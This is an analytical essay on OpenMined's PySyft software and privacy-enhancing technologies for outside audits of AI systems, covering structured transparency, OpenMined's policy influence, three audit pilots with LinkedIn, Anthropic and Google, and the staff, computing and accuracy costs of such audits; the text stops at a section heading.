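# OpenMined's influence on AI governance and critiques of privacy-enhancing technologies for oversight

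## What OpenMined proposes and the argument behind it

OpenMined is an American nonprofit that writes open-source software for studying private data and AI systems without taking a copy of them. Andrew Trask, a researcher in privacy and AI, started it in 2017 and still runs it. He also works at Google, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test of a Google model, lists him at both organisations. OpenMined's main product is PySyft, a free Python library. Its developers first built it for federated learning, in which many holders of data train one model together without pooling their records. With version 0.9, introduced in OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution*, they moved to a broader tool for running approved code on data that someone else holds.

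PySyft uses several privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which allow computation on data while limiting what anyone learns beyond the agreed result. OpenMined argues that these techniques remove the main reasons AI companies give for refusing outside scrutiny. Some of those companies have backed the work. In the acknowledgements of *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined credits a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving and thanks Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, among others, for early funding and support.

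### Why outside scrutiny stalls

An external evaluator is a researcher, auditor or public body that studies an AI system from outside the company that owns it. Most evaluators can only send prompts to the system and read its replies. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a demonstration with OpenMined, considers this a severe limit on what outsiders can find out. Answering many questions requires material that the owner keeps private: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the training data, or the logs of users' prompts and the replies. At a roundtable on AI governance, OpenMined gave the example that an evaluator without access to the training data cannot check whether it included the test questions.

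Owners hesitate to share any of this. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) say owners have legitimate concerns about user privacy, system security and the value of their intellectual property. A confidentiality agreement offers limited protection because an owner has few ways to see what a recipient does with a file.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. A test loses its value once the model has trained on the questions, and an evaluator who runs a test through the company's own interface sends it every question in plain text. Trask and his co-authors cite work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Companies can promise not to log the prompts, but they could still do so by accident. Some test sets are also dangerous in themselves, such as a government's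 questions about biological weapons. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the resulting choice from Google's side, where either the evaluators gave up their prompts or the company gave up its weights.

OpenMined holds that an audit is ultimately about people and that companies often lack the data to show how their products affect them, a difficulty that has drawn less attention than others. A streaming service, for example, does not know how a viewer slept after it recommended a film at midnight. To find out, an evaluator would have to combine the service's records with those of, say, a hospital, and neither would willingly send its files to the other. A neutral intermediary could hold both sets, but it is hard to find one that understands every industry involved and competes in none of them.

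### Putting a question through PySyft

Statistical agencies dealt with a similar problem by bringing the researcher to the data. At the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a researcher with special sworn status enters a secure building without any electronics, works on an official computer and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares this arrangement with an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that outsiders can send to a system from anywhere. An API is cheaper to run, but the owner's engineers must extend it for each new kind of question. With PySyft, the evaluator writes the extension and the owner accepts or rejects it.

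Suppose the evaluator wants to know how toxic a chatbot's replies are. OpenMined's tutorial works through nearly this case, using a 100-row log from GPT-2, an early public language model, in place of a company's private records. The owner starts a server, which OpenMined now calls a datasite, and loads both the real log and a mock version with the same size, columns and data types but invented values.

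The evaluator registers on the server, downloads the mock log, and writes a program that runs each reply through a toxicity classifier and returns the scores. If the program runs on the mock log, it should run on the real one, because the two share a structure. The evaluator then restricts the program to a single use on that dataset and submits it with a short description of the project.

The owner's staff then read the code and try it on the mock data. The two sides may exchange several drafts by email or chat. When the staff are satisfied, they run the program on the real log, inside the owner's systems, and approve the request by depositing the result where the evaluator can download it. The evaluator receives the scores but never sees the log. In the tutorial's version, the owner sees the scores first and could still refuse to release them.

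This is the simplest of five setups that OpenMined describes, and it protects the owner better than the evaluator, who must trust that the log is genuine. More elaborate setups allow other kinds of questions, including ones about the model itself, and add checks meant to make it very hard for an owner to swap or doctor the material. OpenMined's *PySyft* also describes an "air gap" configuration that gives owners more protection. The server that outsiders reach has no connection to the computers holding the data, and an employee carries approved files across. A newer client, PyPI's *Syft-client*, passes requests through storage that organisations already use, such as Google Drive.

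The basic workflow relies on mock data, access controls and a person who reads the code, none of which requires advanced cryptography. PETs are used when that person would be too slow, or when more than one party has information to keep private.

**Differential privacy** adds calibrated random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one person. Under a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Every query uses part of the budget, so an owner could let software approve statistical requests until the budget runs out.

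**Secure enclaves** are hardware-protected parts of a computer that keep their memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Through attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each party compares this with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything. The evaluator can then upload secret prompts, the owner can upload secret weights, and code runs only once both have approved it. Trask and colleagues say this still requires some trust, because the protection fails if the chipmaker and the cloud provider collude, if the chip's secret keys leak, or if the approved software has a vulnerability.

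**Secure multi-party computation** does a similar job in software. The parties exchange protected pieces of their inputs and compute a joint result. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. The method requires heavy message traffic between the parties.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove a statement about hidden information without revealing it. A customer can prove that she is old enough to drink without showing her date of birth, and an AI model's owner could in principle prove that the version the public uses is the one that passed an audit.

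### Structured transparency

OpenMined calls its goal structured transparency, which means letting agreed parties learn agreed facts from private information, and nothing else. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested the phrase, and Trask and four co-authors set out the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, applied the idea to AI. Trask is an author of both papers, so the later one is not an independent check on the idea.

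The framework begins with what Trask and his co-authors call the *copy problem*. Once a company gives away a copy of its chat log, it cannot control what the recipient does with it. Three other problems make this worse. The *bundling problem* is that the facts someone needs come attached to facts they do not. An evaluator may only want to score replies, but the same rows contain users' names and confessions. The *edit problem* is that the recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered the log. A trusted inspector could read everything and vouch for the answer, but this creates the *recursive oversight problem*, because the inspector then knows more than anyone and someone has to watch the inspector. Trask and his co-authors concede that nobody can solve the copy problem. They propose avoiding it by having the company send out an answer and keep the only copy of the log.

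They break the task into five parts. A harder version of the toxicity question, whether the chatbot gives toxic replies more often to women than to men, involves all five. In this hypothetical case, the company holds the chats but does not record its users' sex, while a second organisation does.

*Input privacy* means processing information without being able to read it. Here the evaluator's program has to match the chats with the second organisation's records without any of the three parties seeing another's files. An enclave or multi-party computation can do this.

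*Output privacy* concerns what a reader could infer from the answer. A reader could learn very little from two overall percentages, but a breakdown by town and day might include a figure that covers only one woman's chats. Differential privacy limits such inferences.

*Input verification* gives the evaluator evidence about where the data came from, usually through digital signatures. A signature can show that the log came from the company and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the company logged every conversation.

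*Output verification* is evidence that the two percentages came from running the agreed program on the agreed data. An enclave's attestation can supply that evidence. Open University's teaching page *Structured Transparency* describes output verification as harder than input verification and its methods as still under development.

*Flow governance* determines who can approve, block or change any of this. The Open University page compares it to a safe with a separate lock for each party with a stake in the information. For the chatbot question, the company and the second organisation would each hold a key. Bluemke and her co-authors suggest that funders or groups representing vulnerable people could hold others. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the company could approve or deny every question.

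A given project may not need all five, and strengthening one can weaken another, since checking an input or output may mean revealing some of it. The framework also does not address whether a question deserves an answer. The 2020 paper ends by warning that a malevolent company could use the same tools to learn how to manipulate its users in perfect privacy, and that "one must always ask, 'ideal for whom'?"

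Structured access is a narrower idea with a similar name. Toby Shevlane introduced the term in *Structured access* (2022) to describe a way of releasing AI models in which developers let people use a model at arm's length, restrict what they can do with it, and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own computers and offered through an API, so that it could cut off anyone who broke its rules. This guards against theft and misuse of the model but doesn't hide an evaluator's prompts from the developer. The two ideas overlap in practice. OpenMined calls PySyft a customisable version of structured access, and Shevlane pointed to OpenMined's work as a way for researchers to study a model's inner workings without obtaining its parameters.

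Publishing a model openly solves the evaluator's problem, since anyone can download the weights and test them in private. Bluemke and her co-authors point out that the developer then gives up a commercial advantage and has no technical means of stopping dangerous uses, and that a single company has decided for everyone that the model should be available to all. Open weights also would not settle the question about women and men, because the evidence for that is in the chat logs.

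### The argument

OpenMined gives as its core argument that PETs can resolve the tension between access for auditors and the protection of privacy, security and intellectual property. Laid out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside scrutiny of AI systems needs private assets, such as weights, training data, user logs and evaluators' unpublished tests.
2. Owners refuse access because the usual ways of sharing would expose those assets.
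3. With PETs, an evaluator can get the answer to an agreed question without that exposure.
4. PETs are ready for this use, at a cost that owners and evaluators can afford.
5. Therefore privacy, security and intellectual property no longer justify a refusal.

Supporters differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. Beers and Toner, who wrote for a Georgetown University centre that OpenMined thanks for early support, say only that owners can no longer use the three grounds as "conclusive excuses". An entry headed *OpenMined* on the British government's website goes further, calling them "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Under either wording, owners lose three reasons for refusing oversight but are not obliged to accept it. Beers and Toner want legislation for cases where an owner would rather decline.

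## How far OpenMined has shaped policy on access and audits

OpenMined could influence policy in four ways, and each would leave different evidence. If its ideas have spread, people with no connection to it should be using them. If officials took its advice, they should credit OpenMined for a point in their reports and, ideally, recommend what it asked for. If public bodies value its tools, they should have run them, not just announced a partnership. If OpenMined changed the rules, the text or drafting history of a law or regulation should trace back to it. So far the evidence is strongest for tools, and none has turned up for rules.

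### Ideas and the people who repeat them

Two papers argue for OpenMined's approach to a policy audience. Bluemke and colleagues wrote one in March 2023, when start-ups were already selling AI auditing software but standards had not settled. They advised treating AI governance as a single system of information flows. For example, a firm might build a teaching app on someone else's language model and want proof that its version passed an audit for use with children. An auditor must have tested that version, a registry must hold the result, and the app must be able to check the registry. If three vendors build those pieces without coordinating, the firm cannot get its proof. Bluemke and colleagues therefore recommended open protocols like those of the internet, partly to stop one actor from "effectively 'owning' the AI governance ecosystem". They proposed no legislation. As an example of outside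 scrutiny already under way, they cited a project that used PySyft and was run through the Christchurch Call. Governments, companies and civil society groups formed this coalition to fight extremist content online after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand.

Two years later, Beers and Toner treated the technology as ready and turned to the law. They wanted a "safe harbor" to protect auditors from legal reprisals and account suspensions. They also wanted legislation to compel unwilling owners to cooperate, and gave as an example the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to supply information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

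Both papers have ties to OpenMined. Trask signed the 2023 paper as affiliated with GovAI, Oxford University and OpenMined. Beers and Toner wrote the second paper at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* lists OpenMined as a grantee for work supporting the Christchurch Call project, which is one of the paper's two case studies. Toner directs the grant programme. CSET gives no amount or date for the grant, but *Privacy Security and Innovation Friends Not Foes*, its page for a webinar that Toner and Trask held in September 2024, already mentions the support. The second paper appeared in February 2025, and its text does not mention the grant. The grant is presumably the "early funding" for which OpenMined thanked CSET in August 2026.

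CSET paid OpenMined, so Beers and Toner were not earning a fee by praising it. But Toner's own programme had funded the project she was describing, which gave her reason to hope it had worked. The article is reasonable evidence of what the pilots did, but weaker evidence for its broader judgement that PETs have "reached a new level of maturity".

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded both OpenMined and CSET. *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* records a $6 million grant for software that would give outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems, which followed an earlier grant of $28,320. The funder also gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to a copy of its grant page at Granted AI. Toner used to work at Open Philanthropy. In August 2026, OpenMined thanked her, along with Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and William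 Isaac, who co-wrote Google's account of the 2026 test.

None of this is improper, and much of it is how ideas normally reach policy. When few people understand a technique, its inventors have to write with people who know government, and funders interested in a small field will keep funding the same grantees. The GovAI paper lists Trask's affiliations on its first page. The ties matter mainly because someone who reads the same conclusion in a GovAI paper, a CSET article and an OpenMined post could count three separate opinions when there is closer to one.

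Two March 2025 papers from outside OpenMined are a better test of its influence. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* covers tests of general-purpose models that go further than sending prompts. It organizes its security measures under the five parts of the structured transparency framework. It mentions OpenMined only in passing, alongside two projects for examining the inside of large models, as a sign that technical solutions exist.

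The other paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025), starts from the problem OpenMined describes, that the evaluator and the owner both have secrets to keep. It concludes that current methods don't adequately protect those secrets, especially the evaluator's. The paper appeared a month after Beers and Toner had called the foundational research challenges solved. Its caution was fair, because the trial they relied on for two-way secrecy had used a public model and a public dataset.

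The vocabulary of structured transparency has spread beyond the people who invented it, but there is less evidence that outsiders share OpenMined's confidence in the software. The 2026 test, which used real secrets, gives them more to judge, though the published accounts come from the participants.

### Advice in official reports

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Lacey Strahm, OpenMined's policy lead, replied. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability* summarises her argument that auditors want answers rather than data, and that PETs, though still emerging, were mature enough to provide outside access to companies' AI systems. OpenMined later wrote that its comments "directly informed" the agency's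 March 2024 report.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) partly supports the claim that OpenMined has shaped policy on access and audits. The report drew on more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations, and at least four of its more than 280 notes cite OpenMined.

| Subject | Point for which the report cites OpenMined | Other commenters cited |
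|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | Giving an auditor the underlying data creates serious privacy, security and intellectual property risks | Google DeepMind, Mastercard |
| Access | The government should help outsiders get appropriate access to AI systems | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models |
| Privacy | PETs can reduce the risk to people whose data an evaluation uses | GovAI; researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago |
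| Audit costs | Standardised structured transparency would let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the data | GovAI |

OpenMined's influence is clearest in the entry on audit costs. In response to the objection that mandatory audits cost too much, Goodman listed structured transparency, by name, among four ways to keep the cost down, and presented it as a recommendation from commenters. On trade-offs, the report cites OpenMined only for raising the problem, which several companies had also raised.

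OpenMined slightly overstates its part when it says that NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) cites its advocacy of structured transparency as a way to "balance access with security". Those words come from GovAI's comment, which the report quotes in the same note that cites OpenMined. GovAI had published its paper with Trask only weeks before the NTIA asked for comments, so the two organisations' agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would have been. The researchers in Boston and Chicago, who also urged regulators to encourage PETs, may offer stronger support.

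"Directly informed" is a fair description of the passages on privacy and cost, but it overstates the link to the eight recommendations. In the executive summary, none of the recommendations mentions PETs or structured transparency. The two closest would have federal agencies invest in tools for access to AI systems and support research on such tools. GovAI had asked the government to fund structured transparency tools specifically. Goodman also wrote of tools "that exist or must be developed", a weaker claim than OpenMined's view that the technology was ready.

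The report was also only advisory. Werner (2024) noted in a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* that the Trump administration has since taken AI policy in a different direction.

Trask also made this case to Congress in OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He argued that PETs replace the trade-off between the rights of business and those of civil society with a simpler question, whether a specific question about a specific system should be answered. Taking part in the forum gave him a hearing, but it does not show that he persuaded any senators.

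OpenMined's own list of posts includes headlines about three more official reports. According to one, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made the case for "PETs-Powered Collaboration". OpenMined also announced that a guide to PETs in official statistics had featured its software, and wrote in December 2024 that a congressional task force on AI was looking to PETs as a solution to data problems. These claims are modest even at face value. The Royal Society and congressional headlines concern PETs in general. The guide includes OpenMined's software, but it is about official statistics, and Trask is a founding member of the United Nations' PET laboratory. OpenMined does not claim in any of the headlines that these bodies took its advice on auditing AI.

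Governments have their own reasons to be interested in PETs, so an official report that speaks well of them is poor evidence of OpenMined's influence unless it takes up something more specific to OpenMined. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025), for instance, covers PETs both for improving models with confidential data and for sharing models, but warns that the techniques are "not silver bullets".

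### Tools in public hands

OpenMined came to supply governments with a tool through the Christchurch Call project. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) described the project in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings experts together on AI policy. They wanted to know whether recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, draw people towards terrorist and violent material. In 2021 they had concluded that only the companies could use the best methods for finding out, and they proposed "fact-finding studies" inside the companies. Over the following year they held talks with Twitter, an industry forum on terrorism and members of the Christchurch Call. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced a pilot involving the United States, New Zealand, Twitter and Microsoft, with OpenMined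 providing the technology.

In this account, the demand for inside access came from academics with a question about extremism. OpenMined offered a way to provide it that two governments and two companies were willing to try. The academics welcomed the project but did not think software was enough. Companies had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to the talks, although the questions were about how their systems worked. Knott and colleagues wanted conversations with the engineers to begin immediately and continue after the PETs were in place. They also expected the tools to need changes as the platforms changed and new questions came up.

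Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to study the risks of advanced AI, took on OpenMined as a partner in October 2023. The taskforce said the two were working together "to develop and deploy technical infrastructure" for safety research across governments and research organisations, according to Computer Weekly. OpenMined was one of 11 partners, alongside groups such as RAND and Redwood Research. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) listed the partnership among the institute's efforts to help organisations share information.

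An announcement like that is weak evidence by itself, but trials followed. In 2024 the institute and Anthropic used PySyft for the test on public material, and in 2026 Singapore's counterpart used it to run secret prompts on a Google model. These trials are the best available evidence of influence because two public bodies used the tool as OpenMined intends, one of them with real secrets. However, neither trial shows that an institute uses PySyft routinely.

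Statistical agencies have also taken an interest. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was supporting the agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy in joint analyses of their data. Two US Census Bureau staff members, Walton and Lazovich (2024), presented *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* at a federal research conference, stressing that the views were their own. OpenMined counts the bureau among its partners, so the interest comes from a collaborator. In 2022 NIST, the American standards agency, named a joint team from OpenMined and DeepMind among nine British winners in a US–UK competition for PETs. The competition's "red teams" had not yet attacked the most promising entries to test their privacy protections.

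The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists OpenMined's PySyft in its online portfolio of techniques for checking AI systems. The listing shows that officials thought the software worth describing to others, but it should not be read as an endorsement. OpenMined's *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* called the inclusion a "recognition". But OpenMined speaks as "we" throughout the entry, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, and invites readers to contact it on Slack. The entry contains no test or verdict from the department, so its phrase about "no longer legitimate barriers" is best treated as OpenMined's opinion, not the government's. OpenMined also acknowledges in the entry that PySyft was "not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's assistance".

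### Rules

No known enacted law names OpenMined, requires structured transparency or has a drafting history that traces to either. Statutes seldom name the people who influenced them, so the lack of a mention doesn't rule out influence, but the timing is also evidence against a large role. In 2022, European legislators passed the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms. Trask's paper with GovAI came out the next year, and Trask cited the act as a precedent in his statement to the Senate. American senators had announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021, and it was still a bill when Beers and Toner cited it as an example in 2025.

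In both cases, OpenMined and its allies pointed to laws or proposals written by others as a reason to want tools like theirs. If OpenMined does affect the rules, it may do so through the details of how companies comply, since a duty to provide access leaves much room for debate about how to provide it. It may get a chance to join that debate in Europe, where the European Commission has chosen OpenMined's Peter Ide-Kostic for an expert forum on frontier AI, according to a headline on OpenMined's site.

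## Whether the technology is ready and what it costs

OpenMined's argument depends on whether evaluators can use PETs to answer an agreed question without exposing private assets, and whether owners and evaluators can afford to use them. Three pilots offer the best test of both. OpenMined took part in all three, and most of the public information about them comes from OpenMined or its partners. OpenMined says some of the pilots' shortcomings call for more engineering rather than more research, which is more convincing for some pilots than for others.

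### LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2023

The Christchurch Call project is the only one of the three in which outsiders studied real user data. OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video site, and four external researchers sent questions to both. The first phase ended on November 11, 2023, according to *OpenMined*, the entry on the British government's website. Microsoft had pledged $500,000 to the initiative.

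LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of one user's feed during one session. OpenDP, the project behind the differential privacy software, explains that LinkedIn required the researchers to add noise to their results and that LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets. The first researcher compiled basic statistics on both platforms for the others to build on.

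On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries, and they did not find that Dailymotion's algorithms disproportionately amplified suggestive videos.

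The pilot produced answers to real questions from records that companies seldom share, so it is good evidence that PETs can produce useful statistics from a large log. It is much weaker evidence about extremism, the subject that prompted the project, because none of the analyses that OpenMined lists concerned terrorist or violent material. LinkedIn, a professional networking site, was also an unlikely place to find much of it.

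Twitter was a launch partner, but OpenMined names only LinkedIn and Dailymotion as places where it deployed the software, and does not explain Twitter's absence. Elon Musk bought Twitter the month after the launch, which may be part of the reason.

OpenMined's accounts don't describe any way for the researchers to check that the logs were complete. A table of top posts also leaves out whatever appeared further down the feed. OpenMined overstates the protection when it writes in the government entry that information about individuals "could not be leaked", because differential privacy is only as strict as the privacy budget the data owner sets.

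OpenMined warned that organisations still needed its help with private data, which suggests an engineering problem that is unsurprising in young software. But better software would not have kept Twitter in the project or put extremist content on the list of study topics.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024

The Christchurch researchers wanted answers from the companies' data and had no secret data of their own. A safety test of a private model is harder to arrange because the evaluator's questions may also be secret. In 2024, OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed such a test with public material. They used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions.

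Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, and a researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the assets. After both organisations had read and signed the code, an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other roughly 27 minutes writing and approving a test of five rows.

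The partners blamed the machine time on immature code and called it "easily solvable with additional engineering budget". They were probably right, but machine time was about 4% of the total. They left the other 96% to future research on how organisations could avoid such a long approval process.

The rehearsal showed that two organisations could complete all the steps together, but it could not show that either would trust an enclave with something important to it. OpenMined conceded in 2026 that the pilot had not reached that milestone.

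In February 2025, Beers and Toner wrote in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* that the foundational research challenges had been solved. This is odd, because the pilot's own report listed several open problems. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would often want to hide. Nobody had tried the method on a large cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and the partners wrote that the security of such clusters "must be researched and addressed". Participants also wanted a simpler sign that the enclave was safe, like the lock icon in a web browser. Beers and Toner may have meant only that the underlying techniques existed, which is defensible, but that doesn't mean a company could use them to protect its best model.

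### Google, AVERI and Singapore, 2026

In the third pilot, which Google announced in August 2026, both Google and the two evaluators used real secrets. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model then about a year old. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

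AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, and its own staff judged the replies. The model ran in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud.

Trask and colleagues also proposed a way to handle secret code, a problem the 2024 pilot had left open. Normally, both parties read everything that will run in the enclave. Under the new scheme, an owner may hide sensitive passages, and a tool confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that code she cannot read will not leak her prompts.

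The pilot did not fully meet that standard. Gemini relies on some of Google's own functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering for the project. As a result, nobody could inspect all of the code or check all of it against the list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

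Each of these gaps meant that the evaluators had to trust Google. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. Here Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner, and the company the evaluators were hiding their prompts from. The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles more clearly, since Microsoft hosted the enclave but owned neither the model nor the questions.

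There is no sign that Google saw any prompts. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises not to log prompts had long kept outside tests confidential. The enclave gave the evaluators more assurance than a contract would have, because they could rely partly on technical evidence instead of trust.

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report by Trask and colleagues for the findings, but Trask and colleagues give no scores and do not say how many prompts either evaluator used. They also do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind Google's public service. Without scores, outsiders cannot compare the enclave's results with those of an ordinary test. The pilot is evidence that the method can run on a commercial model, but it adds nothing to public knowledge of how safe that model is.

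The name "double-blind" is open to dispute, because in a clinical trial it means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the treatment. In this pilot, everyone knew which model was being tested and who was testing it, and each side was blind only to the other's secrets. "Mutually confidential" would be more accurate. The claim to be first also holds only with its qualifiers, since Trask and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google service.

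Of the three pilots, this one is the best evidence that the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. In two years, the partners went from working with five rows of public data to working with secrets that mattered to their owners. Engineers know in principle how to replace proprietary functions and make builds reproducible, but the team decided that replacing the functions would take too much work. Flash-Lite also ran on one GPU, while the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues still list secure clusters as a next step. Researchers have found weaknesses in enclave hardware before, so even a finished system would need continued testing and repair.

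### Staff time and computing

An enclave appears to add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, but they took the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and did not measure it themselves. The 2024 rehearsal needed only a modest pair of servers for each organisation besides the enclave. Even if NVIDIA's figure is too low, computing requirements are unlikely to prevent a test of this size.

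Labor is the larger expense. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. OpenMined had hoped that its software would reduce the need for legal agreements. In the government entry, it described technology as protecting confidential information in place of "explicit legal agreements", but lawyers were still needed three years later.

The staff time the pilots took is hard to estimate. Trask and colleagues give neither hours nor money for 2026, though their report's list of 30 authors from five organisations suggests something of the effort involved. The 2024 partners planned to measure how long each organisation needed to get internal permission, but they reported only the 28 minutes spent on the call. Microsoft's pledge does not show the full cost of the Christchurch project, because LinkedIn and Dailymotion also had to prepare data and set budgets. OpenMined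 says the project demonstrated lower access costs, among other things, but gives no figure for PySyft or any alternative.

Some of this work should shrink with practice. Two organisations that have already agreed on a contract and an enclave could reuse both. Code review is harder to reduce because a new question usually needs new code, and the owner needs someone who can spot a program that returns more than it should. An owner can review less code by letting software approve statistical queries within a privacy budget, but the evaluator then gets less accurate results. OpenMined built an automatic option of this kind for the Christchurch project.

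### The price in accuracy

Suppose an owner allows ten counting queries under a total budget of ε = 1, split equally so that each query gets 0.1. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If one person can change a count by at most 1, the noise has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 14.

The noise barely affects a true count of 1,000 cases among 10,000 people. The true rate is 10%, and the reported rate will fall between 9.5% and 10.5% more than 99% of the time. But the noise overwhelms a true count of 5 cases among 50 people, which is also a rate of 10%. The reported count will be off by more than 5 about 61% of the time and negative about 30% of the time. The evaluator could use the whole privacy budget on that one count, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4, but could then make no other queries.

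Logs of behaviour can make this worse, because one person may appear in many rows. If a LinkedIn user could appear in up to 30 sessions, hiding all of them would take 30 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 424. That hardly matters for a total drawn from 70 million rows, but it would make a count of a few hundred unusable. Better methods can use a privacy budget more efficiently, but they cannot remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the noise protects people.

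In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) of the University of Oxford tested how much such restrictions matter by simulating audits on two public datasets. They trained one model to predict reoffending, using data on 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using data on 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They then measured whether each model treated racial groups differently.

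The researchers first ran each audit with complete data and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the disparity. Then they reran the audits with restricted data and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval.

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the original interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy totals from the full audit sample, ε = 0.5 or 1 | 100% |
| Noisy totals from the full audit sample, ε = 0.05 | 63% to 99% |
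| Noisy totals from 1,000 people, ε = 1, large disparity | 52% (parole), 20% (insurance) |
| Individual records, sample cut by 70% | 68% on average |
| Individual records and predictions, 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% on average |
| The same records without the model's predictions | 25% on average |
| Synthetic records | 8% at most |

Differential privacy works well when the sample is large. The full audit samples had about 7,750 people for parole and 66,500 for insurance, and at ordinary privacy budgets the noise did not visibly degrade the estimates. With 1,000 people the estimates scattered more widely, though much of that scatter comes from the small sample itself. Zaccour and colleagues found that even at this size, an auditor using an ε of at least 0.5 would be very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion.

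Cruder ways of limiting data harmed the audits more. In the parole case with a small true disparity, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 individual records pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500. Removing just two or three of the less important variables made the insurance audit unreliable. An auditor who doesn't know which variables the model uses may not notice that any are missing.

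Synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records, did worst. It understated every real disparity, and one well-known method made the models look fair whether they were or not. These results count against an owner who offers synthetic data as a substitute for access, but not against PySyft's mock data, which evaluators use only to prepare their code.

Zaccour and colleagues chose one of the simplest audit tasks, with yes-or-no predictions, known correct outcomes, and records that included each person's race. Harder questions may need more detail than noisy totals can supply, and the researchers recommend that such totals supplement access to individual records, not replace it. Their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), calls remote analysis a compromise between privacy and flexibility. In the study, they cite a remote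 audit of recommender systems, apparently the Christchurch project, as proof that the approach has value if companies cooperate and auditors have enough freedom in what they ask.

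## Whether the technology leaves developers in control

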